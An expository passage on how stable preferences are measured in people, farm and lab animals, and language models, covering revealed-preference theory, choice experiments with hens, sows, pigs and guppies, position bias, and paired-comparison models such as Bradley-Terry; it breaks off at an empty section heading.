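# How stable preferences are measured and tested in people, animals and AI systems

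## What a preference is, and what would make it stable

A preference is a disposition to choose, or to rank, one option above another. Economists infer people's preferences from what they buy and say, and animal scientists infer those of hens and pigs from where they go and how hard they work to get there. More recently, researchers have run similar tests on large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. In every case, the investigator sees only what the subject chooses, says or gives up, and has to show that this reflects a lasting preference. This is hard because a clear result can depend more on the test than on the subject.

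Tests on hens from the 1970s show the difficulty. *Preference and Motivation Testing* (Fraser and Matthews, 1997) reports that hens with 12 hours of free access to a battery cage and a larger pen spent a considerable part of the time in the cage. But in a maze where one turn led to five minutes in a cage and the other to five minutes in an outdoor run, they tended to pick the run. The two results do not flatly contradict each other, because the alternative to the cage was an indoor pen in one test and the outdoors in the other. The tests also differed in the length of the stay and in whether they measured hours spent or turns taken, so nobody can tell from these two results alone which difference mattered. Dawkins, who ran the tests for *Do hens suffer in battery cages?* (1977), also found that a hen's earlier experience strongly influenced whether it chose the run.

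### A pattern in choice or a state of mind

Theorists agree that a preference compares two things (a person can like tea on its own, but can only prefer it to something else). They disagree about what sort of thing a preference is.

Economists once held that a person prefers whatever gives her more pleasure. Vilfredo Pareto objected that nobody could measure amounts of pleasure accurately, and that economists should make do with rankings. In 1938 Paul Samuelson went further, proposing to "start anew" by "dropping off the last vestiges of the utility analysis" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences*, 2006). Under his proposal, preferring X to Y means choosing X when Y is available, and the definition makes no reference to the mind. The term revealed preference comes from this proposal and refers to a preference that researchers infer from choices. They infer a stated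 preference from what a subject says it would choose or how it rates the options.

Samuelson's programme produced tools that economists of every persuasion use. If a finite record of choices meets certain conditions, economists can fit a utility function to it, which assigns a number to each option, and use that function to predict choices not yet observed. For choices from budgets, the condition is the generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP). Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, separates this research programme from two philosophical claims often associated with it. One is that choices are the only evidence economists should use. The other, which Beck attacks, is that preferences are nothing more than patterns in choice.

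The main argument against that last claim is that choices also depend on beliefs, so a choice alone does not determine a preference. If Sam eats a spoonful of wasabi after mistaking it for avocado, an observer who concludes that Sam prefers wasabi will predict Sam's next meal badly. A second argument is that people use preferences to explain choices. They say that a diner ordered the falafel because she prefers vegetarian food, but if her preference is just her pattern of ordering, it does not explain her order.

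According to *The Utility-Maximizing Model of Rationality*, the economist Amartya Sen argued in *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* (1973) that a choice can "reveal" a preference only if there is some inner state to reveal, and that it is then an open question whether behaviour expresses or hides that state. The philosopher Daniel Hausman also takes preferences to be mental. He defines them as a person's overall comparative evaluations, which take into account everything she cares about. In *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, Dietrich and List (2016) compare such states to electrons, which physicists also infer and do not see. They accuse behaviourists of confusing a theory's evidence with its content, and give the example of archaeologists, who dig up pots to develop theories about how people lived.

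Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, defends the behavioural view against the wasabi case. Thoma concedes that the theorist needs some facts about the subject's mind to say what the options were, but denies that anything more follows. If the option was "eat what looks like avocado", Sam's choice fits the rest of Sam's behaviour, and the preference itself can still be a pattern in that behaviour. Beck is not persuaded. Guala rejects both views and argues that preferences are belief-dependent dispositions that many different underlying mechanisms could produce.

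The definition at the start of this section is closest to that last position. A disposition is more than a record of past choices, since it covers choices the subject has not yet faced, and it does not require any particular inner life. The argument from belief matters most for the design of experiments, because an experimenter on either side has to know what the subject takes the options to be. Fraser and Matthews note that hens that had lived in cages tended at first to choose a cage over an outdoor run, but a few minutes in the run were enough to overcome this. An experimenter could therefore learn little from the hens' early choices about whether they preferred life outdoors.

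### Four meanings of "stable"

Researchers who call a preference stable may mean any of four things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for the others.

Calling a preference stable may mean that the subject gives the same answer on repeated trials, a short time apart, with nothing else changed. Animals rarely repeat their choices perfectly, and it is hard to tell why. Hens offered a range of cage sizes, for example, always spend some time in the ones they favour less. Christine Nicol, who observed this, pointed out that individual hens might differ, that their preferences might shift, or that the birds might just be patrolling. Testing each of these explanations requires a different experiment.

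Stability over time means that a preference lasts for days, months or years. When researchers let sows choose their flooring for three weeks, the sows at first strongly preferred concrete, which they knew, to metal and plastic. This preference weakened over several weeks as they got used to the alternatives. A one-day test would have shown a clear preference for concrete and misled anyone choosing flooring for a barn.

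A preference can also be stable or unstable across settings. Fraser's first attempt to find out whether pigs prefer straw to bare concrete gave very inconsistent results. Later work explained why: pigs are strongly attracted to straw when they forage but nearly indifferent to it when they use a feeder or a water dispenser. They prefer to lie on it when it is cool and avoid lying on it when it is warm, and a sow's preference for straw rises sharply just before she gives birth. Whether pigs prefer straw therefore has no single answer, but the preference is quite orderly once you account for what the pig is doing and how warm it is.

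Finally, a preference may change when the test method changes. One team let sows choose where to give birth among three open-ended stalls with solid sides in a large room, and the sows used the narrowest most. Another team built three stalls radiating from a central hub, and the sows strongly preferred the widest. Fraser and Matthews suggest that the sows may have chosen the narrow open-ended stall because its solid sides gave more visual cover than those of a wide one. They also suggest that the exit may have mattered, since a sow could walk straight through the open-ended stalls but had to back out of the ones around the hub. Under either explanation, at least one of the experiments measured something other than a preference for width.

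When two methods disagree about a preference, the cause is usually a measurement problem. But some psychologists think that people often construct a preference when asked for it, out of whatever considerations the question brings to mind. The philosopher Robert Nozick held a similar view, that reasons "do not come with previously assigned weights" and that deciding is partly a matter of assigning them. If that is right for a given choice, two methods can disagree because the person had no settled preference to measure.

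### Coherence

Preferences are stable if the subject answers the same question the same way each time, and coherent if its answers to different questions are consistent with one another. The two standard requirements for coherence are completeness and transitivity. Preferences are complete if, for any two options, the subject either prefers one or is indifferent between them. They are transitive if a subject that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Together, these requirements make it possible to rank a finite set of options in a single order, with ties allowed. If a subject chooses A over B, B over C and C over A, the three options form an intransitive triple, and no ranking fits those choices.

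The traditional argument that circular preferences are a defect is the money pump. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, a stamp collector prefers stamp A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay 10 cents for any swap she favours. Starting with A, she pays to exchange it for C, then C for B, then B for A. She now has the stamp she started with and is 30 cents poorer, and the dealer can start again. The argument works only if stamps and money can be traded together and each swap is always worth some payment, regardless of earlier trades. A collector who notices what is happening and stops trading loses only a small amount.

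A subject's preferences can be coherent at any one time and still change. Someone who ranks tea over coffee over water on Monday, and exactly the reverse on Friday, has complete and transitive preferences on both days. Preferences can also be stable but incoherent. Suppose a buyer compares three boxes of Christmas ornaments, each holding a red, a green and a blue ball. She prefers box 1 to box 2 because its red ball is nicer and the boxes otherwise seem equal to her. In the same way, she prefers box 2 to box 3 for its green ball alone, and box 3 to box 1 for its blue ball alone. These three preferences form a cycle, even though she may give the same answers every day for the rest of her life.

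Coherence is also weaker evidence than it looks. If a subject compared three options in pairs and tossed a coin for each choice, its choices would still form a consistent ranking in six of the eight equally likely outcomes. Only the other two would be circular, with A chosen over B, B over C, and C over A, or the reverse.

Choices that look inconsistent may be reasonable. Suppose a dinner guest declines the last apple in a bowl, but would take an apple if there were also an orange. Adding an orange she does not want changes her choice, which breaks a standard rule of consistent choice, yet her behaviour makes sense to anyone who knows that taking the last piece is impolite. Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, concludes that nobody can judge whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the chooser's aims, values or norms. The guest's choices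 do satisfy the rule if "the last apple" and "an apple with other fruit left" count as different options, but a theorist who may redescribe options freely can make any choices look consistent.

### Reliability, validity and what a single choice contains

Psychologists judge a test partly by its retest reliability, which is how closely a second measurement of the same subjects reproduces the first. Suppose four people rate liquorice out of ten and give it 9, 7, 3 and 1. If they give it 8, 7, 4 and 1 a week later, the test is reliable. If they instead give it 1, 3, 7 and 9, the group's average is still 5, but the ratings don't measure a lasting preference in any of the four.

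Construct validity is whether a test measures what it claims to measure. In one experiment, hens had to peck a key to move a motorised barrier and enlarge their cage. Hens naturally peck to get food but walk to reach a new place. A hen that seldom pecks the key may care little about space, or pecking may be an unnatural way for her to get it. Fraser and Matthews doubt that such a result can be trusted without checks.

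A test can be highly reliable without being valid. If a subject always took the option with the shorter name, its choices would be transitive and would be the same each time the test was repeated, but we couldn't infer from them how it ranked the goods.

A measured choice mixes at least three things: the preference, random variation, and the effect of the procedure. Simple arithmetic can sometimes separate the preference from the effect of the procedure. Suppose an animal picks food A over food B on 80 per cent of trials when A is on the left, and on 40 per cent when A is on the right. If the two influences add, the preference for A is the average, 60 per cent, which is 10 points above an even split. Half the difference, 20 points, is position bias, a tendency to pick an option because of where it appears. An experimenter who always put A on the left would have reported a strong preference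 for A. Random variation remains even after this correction. An animal with a 60 per cent chance of picking A on each trial will pick it five times or fewer in more than a third of ten-trial sessions.

More trials reduce noise, and swapping sides cancels a bias towards one side. Neither corrects for an influence the experimenter hasn't thought of. Even a thousand choices by the sows among the open-ended stalls would not have revealed that the narrow stalls were also the most sheltered.

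### What is different about a language model

A language model receives a text, the prompt, and computes a score for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The software turns the scores into probabilities, draws one token, adds it to the text and repeats. A setting called temperature governs the draw. If token i has score z_i and the temperature is T, then

P(i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T),

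where the sum runs over all the tokens j. Take a question with two possible answers whose scores differ by 1. The model gives the favoured answer 73 per cent of the time at a temperature of 1, 88 per cent at 0.5, and practically always as the temperature approaches zero.

Getting the same answer repeatedly is therefore weak evidence of a strong preference. At a temperature near zero, a model may choose the same option 100 times in a row even if its probabilities for the two options were 51% and 49%. To measure how strongly it leans, researchers have to look at the probabilities or sample many answers at a higher temperature. Many current models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and a randomly sampled word early in the reasoning can change the answer.

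A model carries nothing over from one conversation to the next unless the surrounding software puts earlier text back into the prompt. An experimenter can therefore ask the same question in ten thousand fresh conversations without fatigue or memory of earlier answers affecting the results. But a retest means something different for a model than for a person. When a person gives the same answer a month later, the preference has lasted through a month of experience. Nothing happens to a model in that month that could change its preference unless the developer alters it, and then the retest compares two different models.

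Training also makes a language model's stated preferences hard to interpret. Developers first train the model to predict a vast amount of text, most of it written by people with preferences of their own. They then train it to respond as a particular character, usually a helpful assistant, though it can still write in other voices if prompted. Its answer that it would rather write a poem than a tax form may reflect a disposition that would also guide its behavior when given a free choice of tasks. Training may equally have taught the assistant character to give that answer. To tell these apart, experimenters need more than one instrument, meaning a procedure or question format.

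People now give AI systems long tasks and leave many small decisions to them, and stable preferences would help to predict those decisions. A system with unstable preferences may be open to exploitation. If it buys and sells for its owner, it could lose money the way the stamp collector does, and if its choices depend on the order or wording of the offers, the other party can choose the order and wording to its own advantage.

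The remaining reason is welfare, which requires a much longer inference. Animal scientists took up preference tests to learn what is good for animals. Fraser and Matthews judge that the environments an animal prefers will often promote its welfare, but not when the choice is beyond its senses or understanding, or when it sets a short-term benefit against a long-term one. Whether a language model has any welfare at all is unsettled. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes mentalists who hold that machines, like plants and institutions, can behave in ways that fit a ranking but have no states of mind. Functionalists instead hold that a preference is whatever plays the right part in producing behaviour, so a machine could have one in the same sense as an animal. A choice experiment cannot decide between these views, because both allow that a machine's choices might be perfectly stable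 and coherent.

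## Letting animals choose between places and goods

Preference testing entered farm animal science through an inquiry into welfare. In 1965 the ethologist W. H. Thorpe, a member of the Brambell Committee on indoor livestock farming in Britain, suggested in an appendix to its report that scientists could "ask" animals where they wanted to live. Fraser and Matthews quote his example of African buffalo that were captured in Kenya, kept in yards like those used for cattle, and then released into Nairobi National Park. At nightfall the buffalo came back and tried to get into their old paddocks. Thorpe thought these animals could be asked because they had lived both in captivity and in the wild. But this was a chance observation, and nobody could tell whether the buffalo liked the yards, feared lions or were returning to what was familiar.

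The first experiment tested one of the committee's recommendations. The committee had recommended heavy rectangular mesh for cage floors instead of fine hexagonal "chicken wire", because it believed hens' feet gripped the wire badly. In 1973 Hughes and Black compared flooring materials two at a time, putting a different one in each half of a cage and recording how long hens spent on each. The hens had no strong preferences, but on the whole they favoured the chicken wire. The experiment did not show how the wire affected their feet over months.

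Dawkins's tests of cages, pens and runs, described earlier, followed in 1977. She suggested that her hens may have shown no preference between the cage and the indoor pen because they did not find the two very different. The pen differed mainly in its size and its wood shavings. Hens that had been living outside consistently chose the run by a wide margin. Dawkins also tested the run against food and companions, an early attempt to find out how strong the preference was.

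### Four designs and what they record

In a free-access test, the experimenter joins two or more compartments, puts one option in each and lets the animal come and go for hours, days or weeks. NC3Rs' *Evaluating enrichment approach 2*, guidance from the British centre that promotes alternatives to animal experiments, gives the example of two cages linked by a tube. Both contain food, water and litter, but one is lit at 100 lux and the other at 250. The experimenter records how long the animal spends in each cage and how often it enters.

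In a T-maze, the animal walks up a stem to a junction, where it must turn left or right. The experimenter then shuts it in the chosen arm with whatever that arm contains for a fixed time before returning it to the start. The experimenter usually runs a few trials with one arm blocked first, so that the animal has experienced both outcomes before it chooses. The experimenter records which way the animal turns and its latency, the time it takes to reach an arm.

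Two-bottle tests measure consumption. The experimenter weighs two drinking bottles, hangs them on the cage for a day or two, swaps their positions halfway through, and then weighs them again. If a mouse drinks 6 ml of sugar water and 2 ml of plain water, its preference score for sugar water is 6/8, or 75 per cent. A bottle on an empty cage shows how much is lost to dripping.

Researchers use conditioned place preference to test things they can't set out side by side, such as the effects of a drug. A rat or mouse first explores a box with two compartments that look and feel different. Over several sessions, the experimenter confines it to one compartment after giving it the drug and to the other after giving it saline. On the test day, the animal gets no drug and can move freely between the compartments. If it spends more time in the drug compartment than it did before, or more than untreated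 animals do, the experimenter infers that the drug was rewarding.

That inference depends on details of the procedure. The same drug can make an animal prefer a compartment where it felt the pleasant early effects, or avoid one where it felt only the unpleasant later effects. Some experimenters pair the drug with whichever compartment the animal liked less at the start, so a drug that only calmed the animal's fear of that compartment would look rewarding. The preference fades if the animal keeps visiting the compartment without the drug, but a small dose or a foot shock can bring it back, so an animal that stops showing the preference hasn't necessarily lost it.

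The measures can disagree even when each is accurate. If a hen visits a litter tray ten times for three minutes each and a feeding area five times for twenty minutes each, she favours the litter two to one by visits but spends only 23 per cent of the total time there. A short activity can matter a great deal to an animal, while a long stay may only mean that it needed somewhere to sleep. Latency reflects boldness as well as eagerness, since a timid animal is slow to approach anything. Consumption depends on how filling the food or drink is as well as how good it tastes.

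Free access and the T-maze also present different choices. An animal with free access can use both options, moving on when it has had enough of one, whereas an animal in the maze has to go without one option for a while after choosing the other. Differences like this between tests can produce apparently contradictory results. Baldwin and Start (1985), in *Illumination preferences of pigs*, found that pigs would work to obtain light but preferred to spend their time where it was dimmer. Both results would be expected if pigs wanted some light, but not much.

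### Familiar floors and strange tanks

*Sow Preference for Types of Flooring in Farrowing Crates* (Phillips, Fraser and Thompson, 1996) reports the experiment with the sows described earlier, which came to accept unfamiliar floors. The team took nine sows from a room with a concrete floor and gave each of them three crates around a central hub. One crate had a concrete floor, one had plastic-coated rods and one had bare galvanised steel rods. A camera took a picture every three minutes, from a few days before the sow gave birth until 13 days after. The team scored where the sows rested, because sows rest for about 85 per cent of the time.

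Around the time they gave birth, the sows lay mostly on concrete. By the second week the difference between the floors was no longer statistically significant, but most of the sows still rested on concrete more than on any other floor. With so few animals, the test could easily have missed a real difference. Familiarity was only one possible reason for the change, because the sows had also given birth and started nursing in the meantime.

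To test the effect of familiarity, the team housed 18 more sows for a week before the test, six on each of the three floors. The week changed the result, as five of the six sows housed on concrete spent most of their resting time on it, and four of the six housed on metal used metal most before giving birth. The behaviour of the sows housed on plastic-coated rods is harder to explain. Before giving birth, they made little use of the plastic but used metal more, and concrete less, than the concrete group did. The metal and plastic floors both consisted of parallel rods with gaps, so perhaps these sows had got used to rods in general.

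The preference against metal during and just after birth survived all this. All six sows that had favoured metal beforehand moved to another floor. Phillips and colleagues suggest that metal feels cold against an udder that has just become warm and swollen, and that a sow that avoids it will also choose a warmer place for her piglets. Phillips, Fraser and Pawluczuk (2000), in *Floor temperature preference of sows at farrowing*, later found that sows' preferred floor temperature changes at this time, which fits this explanation.

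The usual remedy for the effects of familiarity is to give animals experience of every option before scoring begins, and then run the test long enough to see whether their preference changes. Researchers could do this more often. Turner, Whittaker and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Test Design in Applied Animal Settings*, reviewed 74 papers on tests in zoos, farms and homes, and concluded that changes in preference over time remain understudied and poorly understood.

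The apparatus can be unfamiliar too. In *Habituation with apparatus and group testing improves assessment of fish preferences*, Varracchio, Paci and colleagues (2025) put 24 young guppies, one at a time, into tanks with live plants at one end and nothing at the other. Half an hour after a fish arrived, the average preference score for the plants was 50 per cent, as expected by chance. After five days it was 64 per cent, so a test that ended on the first day would have missed the preference.

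The team attributes the change to the fish settling into the tanks. But the guppies were only four days old when they entered and had more than doubled in age by the second test, so growing up could also explain it. The experiment had no group of older newcomers to separate the two explanations. The team also points out that the preference may have changed in kind, with the fish seeking plants first as a refuge and later as a place to live.

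Researchers ran three more versions of the test to get a clearer result. Dividing the tank with perforated panels gave 61 per cent and using wild guppies gave 60, neither clearly different from chance. Testing the fish in groups of five gave 70 per cent, and fewer fish lingered in the middle of the tank. Being in a group may calm guppies and let them choose more naturally. They may also follow one another, which would make a weak preference in a few fish look like a stronger one in the whole group. This matters for finding out what a single fish prefers, though it may not matter much for designing an aquarium.

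The fish also show how hard it is to interpret a score near chance. Varracchio and colleagues list three possibilities: the animal has no preference, it cannot tell the options apart, or it isn't motivated to choose. Rats, for example, quickly learn to avoid a poisoned food by its flavour but not by its colour or pellet size, although they can presumably see both. In a test that relied on colour, they could therefore appear indifferent between a safe food and one that had made them ill.

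### When the apparatus changes the question

The conflict over whether sows prefer narrow or wide stalls depends on what "wide" meant in each experiment. Baxter's stalls in 1991 were gaps of 550, 950 and 1,350 mm between solid parallel walls. *Spatial Preferences of farrowing sows* (Petchey, 1991) used the same three spacings, chosen to roughly match the width, height and length of a sow's body, and Baxter may well have been describing the same trial. According to *Nest site choice by farrowing sows offered cubicles or parallel walls*, the narrowest gap was the most popular place in Petchey's experiment, where 44 per cent of the sows gave birth in it.

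In *Sow preference for farrowing-crate width*, Phillips, Fraser and Thompson (1992) ran two experiments with crates arranged around a hub. In one, nine sows chose between widths of 450, 600 and 750 mm, and preferred the widest during and after birth but not before. In the other, twelve sows chose between 450, 750 and 1,200 mm, and preferred the widest throughout. Only the 1,200 mm crate was wide enough for a sow to turn around in, and the team concluded that the sows wanted room to turn. In the open-ended gaps a sow had no need to turn, so extra width mostly reduced her shelter.

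Other evidence also suggests that shelter mattered. *Behavioural observations of peri-parturient sows and the development of alternative farrowing accommodation*, a review, reports that sows' preference for enclosed spaces weakened when the fences were open bars. It also cites a count of 100 nests, of which 89 per cent were sheltered on at least one side. Phillips, Fraser and Thompson (1991), in *Preference by sows for a partially enclosed farrowing crate*, found that less experienced sows preferred some enclosure at the sides, but that this preference largely disappeared in sows with repeated experience of open crates.

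Studies of hens have produced a similar conflict. Dawkins (1981), in *Priorities in the cage size and flooring preferences of domestic hens*, found that hens put litter ahead of space and would enter cages so small that they could hardly turn around to reach it. Lagadic and Faure (1987), in *Preferences of domestic hens for cage size and floor types*, had hens peck a key to enlarge their cages and found that litter had a low priority compared with space. Both studies found that hens like litter and larger cages, but they disagreed about which comes first, which a farmer with a limited budget would need to know.

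Fraser and Matthews recommend "constructive replication", which means repeating an experiment with the same main features but somewhat different methods. Researchers can also vary one feature at a time. When pigs were offered ramps that differed only in slope, then only in lighting, then only in width and so on, they showed clear preferences about slope and grip and seemed indifferent to the other features. A third method is to offer many products, measure their properties and see which properties predict choice. Farmer and Christison did this with floors and found that weaned pigs tended to choose floors with good grip, while very young piglets chose floors that did not draw heat from their bodies. Results like these apply to a new floor or ramp better than a ranking of brands does.

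### What the animal is doing at the time

Fraser's first straw experiment gave inconsistent results because it averaged over conditions in which pigs want different things. If a pig spends 80 per cent of its resting time on straw on cool days and 20 per cent on warm ones, it would average 63 per cent in a week with five cool days and appear to prefer straw. In a week with only two cool days, the same pig would average 37 per cent and appear to avoid straw, even though its preferences on cool and warm days had not changed.

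Straw also serves several purposes. *The effect of bedding on the behaviour and welfare of pigs*, another review, lists three that Fraser identified: it makes the floor more comfortable, gives pigs something to do and adds bulk to their diet. Bulk should matter more to a sow on restricted rations than to a growing pig that can eat as much as it likes. Researchers can account for this kind of variation by recording for long enough to cover it and scoring each activity separately. One team tracked gerbils electronically for 48 hours in compartments with different lighting and found that they clearly preferred dim light for sleeping but not at other times.

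### Sides, habits and cues

Position bias, which animal researchers call side bias, can be much stronger than experimenters might expect. In *Lateral bias in the domestic pig*, Williams, Muns and colleagues (2025) put a barrier between 50 piglets and some pieces of apple and recorded which way each piglet went round it. Both routes led to the same apple. At six weeks old, 37 of the 50 piglets were side-biased, which the team defined as going the same way at least nine times out of ten. Of these, 25 favoured the left and 12 the right. If the piglets had chosen at random, only about one of the 50 would have met this criterion.

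The piglets' biases were fairly stable, with a correlation of 0.47 between the directions they chose at three and six weeks, but they rarely carried over to other tasks. A piglet that went left around the barrier was not reliably more likely to step onto a block with its left foot, so an experimenter can't use side bias measured in one apparatus to correct for it in another. The bias may also have been partly learned, since a piglet that found apple by going left the first time had some reason to go left again.

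Swapping the options between sides keeps a side bias from being mistaken for a preference. But if an animal goes left on every trial, each option gets exactly half of its choices, which hides any preference it has. The experimenter therefore needs to look at individual animals, and perhaps to increase the penalty for a wrong choice or make the options more distinct. In a free-access test, the experimenter can swap the options after the animal has settled. Sherwin and Nicol (1994), in *Dichotomy in choice of nest characteristics by caged laying hens*, gave 24 hens two nests with different floors and exchanged the floors three times in 110 days. The hens did not all respond in the same way. Such a swap can distinguish a hen that follows the floor from one that is attached to the place, a difference that an average across hens would hide.

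Mice and rats have a different habit. After visiting one arm of a T-maze, they tend to visit the other next, even if they found food in the first, probably because checking more than one place is a good way to forage. A mouse that alternated strictly would enter each arm five times in ten trials, whatever the arms contained. These totals would suggest indifference, but a mouse choosing at random would have only a 1 in 512 chance of alternating perfectly. Experimenters can reduce alternation by leaving longer gaps between trials and detect it by checking whether each choice depends on the last.

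An animal may also be responding to the experimenter. In Berlin in the early 1900s, a horse called Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic by tapping out answers with his hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans usually failed when the questioner didn't know the answer, and also failed when he couldn't see the questioner. Pfungst worked out that questioners unknowingly leaned forward slightly to watch the hoof and straightened up when the count was right, and that Hans stopped tapping when they straightened up.

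The same mistake is easy to make in a preference test. A handler who knows which arm holds the litter may set a hen down facing it, or glance that way while the hen hesitates. The best protection is to use a handler who doesn't know where the options are. If that isn't possible, the handler can stay out of sight while cameras or light beams across the passages record the hen's choices.

### Gilts in a pen with stalls

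*Gilts prefer an open pen to a stall* (Ede, Ceribelli and Parsons, 2024) dealt with many of these problems in a single free-access test. Gilts are young female pigs that have not yet had a litter. The team chose them because they had no experience of breeding stalls, and housed them in ten groups of three that already knew one another. Each group had an open area and three stalls, which the gilts could enter and leave as they pleased. Food and water were available in both places, so a hungry gilt had no reason to favour either. Cameras recorded the gilts for seven days, and once an hour observers noted where each one was. One gilt went lame, leaving 29.

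The team assumed that a gilt with no preference would spend 71 per cent of her time in the open area, because it made up 71 per cent of the floor. By that standard, 21 of the 29 gilts preferred the open area and eight preferred a stall. The median gilt spent 95.2 per cent of her time in the open area.

Whether the minority of gilts count as preferring the stall depends on the benchmark, which assumes that an indifferent pig would divide her time in proportion to floor area. By this measure, a gilt who spent 60 per cent of her time in the open would count as preferring the stall, even though she spent most of her time outside it. The lowest share of time that any gilt spent in the open was 44.6 per cent. The assumption is sensible, but an indifferent pig might equally treat the pen and the stall as two places and divide her time evenly between them. Fewer gilts would then have counted as preferring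 the stall.

The preference also shifted during the week. On the first night, 27 gilts preferred the open area and two preferred a stall. By the last night, 19 preferred the open area, nine preferred a stall and one showed no preference. In the team's statistical model, the odds of finding a gilt in the open fell by 30 per cent each day. At that rate, a gilt with a 97 per cent chance of being in the open at the start would have about a 79 per cent chance six days later. Ede and colleagues suggest that the gilts grew bored with a bare pen and curious about the stalls, or lost their fear of the stalls once they learned that they could get out. The test ended too soon to show whether the decline would level off.

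Gilts also used the stalls more at night, but the team could not establish why. Gilts that had interacted more with a new object in a separate test also spent more time in the stalls, which is consistent with some visits being exploration.

Earlier studies had found nearly the opposite. In one, sows with free access to stalls spent less than 20 per cent of their time in the open on average. Ede and colleagues think the main reason is that those sows could eat and drink only in the stalls. This is plausible, but the earlier groups were also larger and included older sows, so a direct test would have to move only the feeders. Ede and colleagues' own result can't show whether gilts chose the open area for the room or the company, because a stall holds only one pig and the open area offered more of both.

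### How much it matters, and whether both options are bad

Even a perfectly controlled choice between two options shows only which one an animal prefers, not how strongly. Someone offered £10 or £10.01 will take the larger sum every time, though the penny hardly matters to them, and an animal may choose just as consistently when the difference matters as little to it. Statistical significance doesn't measure strength either, because it grows with the number of trials. An animal that picks one option 55 per cent of the time over 1,000 independent trials has a statistically clear preference but may barely care which it gets. Fraser and Matthews add that preference tests are especially likely to pick up small differences, since the same animal meets both options at the same time and in almost the same place. To find out how much an animal wants something, researchers have to make it work to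 get it, for example by pushing a heavier door.

A choice also does not show that the animal accepts what comes with it. Hens keep using trap-nests, which shut behind them and may hold them for hours after laying without food, water or company. Ian Duncan, an early critic of preference testing, argued that a hen enters the nest in response to her urge to lay, without taking into account the confinement that follows.

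The test also ranks only the options the experimenter provided. NC3Rs warns that an animal may be choosing whichever option causes it less discomfort. The gilts' open area was slatted concrete, with no straw and nothing to root in. A pig could prefer it to a stall and still be badly housed in either.

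## Forced choices between pairs, and the scales built from them

In a forced choice, the subject has to pick one of the options shown. To rank a longer list, researchers usually present every possible pair. With n options there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so five options make 10 pairs and twenty make 190. In *Advancing preference testing in humans and animals*, Pfefferle, Talbot and colleagues (2025) prefer pairs to the quicker method of presenting all the options at once, because options presented together influence one another. Mice, for example, drink more in total when they have more bottles to choose from.

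### From pairs to a scale

Counting how often each option wins gives a ranking but doesn't show how far apart the options are. To estimate those distances, researchers need a model of how choices arise. According to *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (Cattelan, 2012), the most common models are based on Louis Thurstone's work in the 1920s and a 1952 paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry.

The Bradley-Terry model gives each option i a positive number w_i, its worth, and assumes that

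P(i chosen over j) = w_i / (w_i + w_j).

Doubling every worth does not change the probabilities, so researchers usually scale the worths to add up to 1. *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms* (2022) explains that if β_i is the logarithm of w_i, the log-odds of choosing i over j are β_i − β_j.

Suppose options A, B and C have worths of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The subject should then choose A over B 67 per cent of the time, B over C 75 per cent and A over C 86 per cent. As odds, these are 2 to 1, 3 to 1 and 6 to 1. The third must be the product of the first two, so the model can fail. If the subject chose A over C only 70 per cent of the time, no set of worths would match all three results, and the software would find the set that makes the observed choices most probable. With equal numbers of trials for each pair, the best worths are 0.51, 0.34 and 0.15, which predict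 60, 69 and 77 per cent. Each prediction is off by about seven points. If errors that large persisted over many trials, one number per option would be a poor summary of the subject's choices.

Thurstone assumed that the value of each option fluctuates from trial to trial in a bell curve around its average, and that the subject takes whichever option is worth more at that moment. In the simplest version, the fluctuations are independent and equally large for every option, so that

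P(i chosen over j) = Φ(μ_i − μ_j),

where μ_i is the average value of option i, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and the unit of value is the standard deviation of the difference between two options. A 67 per cent preference for A over B puts them 0.43 units apart, and a 75 per cent preference for B over C puts those two 0.67 apart. A and C are then 1.1 units apart, and the model predicts that the subject will choose A over C 87 per cent of the time, one point more than Bradley-Terry. *Bayesian Paired-Comparison with the bpcs Package* (2021) likewise describes the two models' estimates as nearly identical and favours Bradley-Terry partly because it is easier to compute. Models of this kind also lie behind the utility scales that researchers have fitted to the choices of language models.

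The distances on these scales still reflect how consistently a subject chooses, not how much it cares. If a person always takes £10.01 over £10, the scale would place the two sums infinitely far apart. When a group's choices are pooled, the distances can also reflect disagreement between its members. If 16 of 25 people firmly prefer A and the other nine firmly prefer B, the fitted worths are the same as for one person who picks A 64 per cent of the time.

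### Correcting for position

Showing each pair equally often in both arrangements is called counterbalancing. Researchers can also estimate the position bias by adding a term, δ, to the model. When option i is on the left, the log-odds of choosing it over j are

β_i − β_j + δ,

and when it is on the right they are β_i − β_j − δ.

The animal described earlier picked food A on 80 per cent of trials when A was on the left and 40 per cent when A was on the right. The log-odds of choosing A are 1.39 and −0.41. Their average, 0.49, corresponds to a 62 per cent preference for A. Half their difference, 0.90, is δ, so the animal would go left 71 per cent of the time if the foods were equally good.

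Averaging the percentages gives 60, which is close enough here but not when the bias is stronger. Suppose an animal's preference alone would make it choose the better food 88 per cent of the time, and its position bias alone would make it choose its favoured side 88 per cent of the time. Together, they would make it choose the better food 98 per cent of the time when that food was on the favoured side and 50 per cent when it was on the other. The average is 74 per cent, so an experimenter who counterbalanced but left out the position term would correctly identify the preferred food but understate the preference. If the experimenter had tested only this pair and always put A on the left, no model could separate preference from position bias.

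### Counting circles

When three options are compared in pairs, two of the eight possible outcomes are circular, so a subject choosing at random produces an intransitive triple 25 per cent of the time. A subject that always chooses the option on the left produces them at the same rate if the experimenter randomises the sides.

Five options contain 10 triples and seven contain 35. Researchers don't need to look for longer circles separately, because every longer circle contains a circular triple. Suppose a subject chooses A over B, B over C, C over D and D over A. If it also chooses C over A, A, B and C form a circle. If it chooses A over C instead, A, C and D form a circle.

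The number of circular triples is a crude measure of how far a subject is from having a ranking. *Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) gives an example with 102 options, numbered 0 to 101, in which the subject chooses the higher number from every pair but one. If the exception is choosing 0 over 2, there is one circular triple. If it is choosing 0 over 101, there are 100. In both cases, changing that one choice would restore a perfect ranking.

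### Pictures, juices and mouse houses

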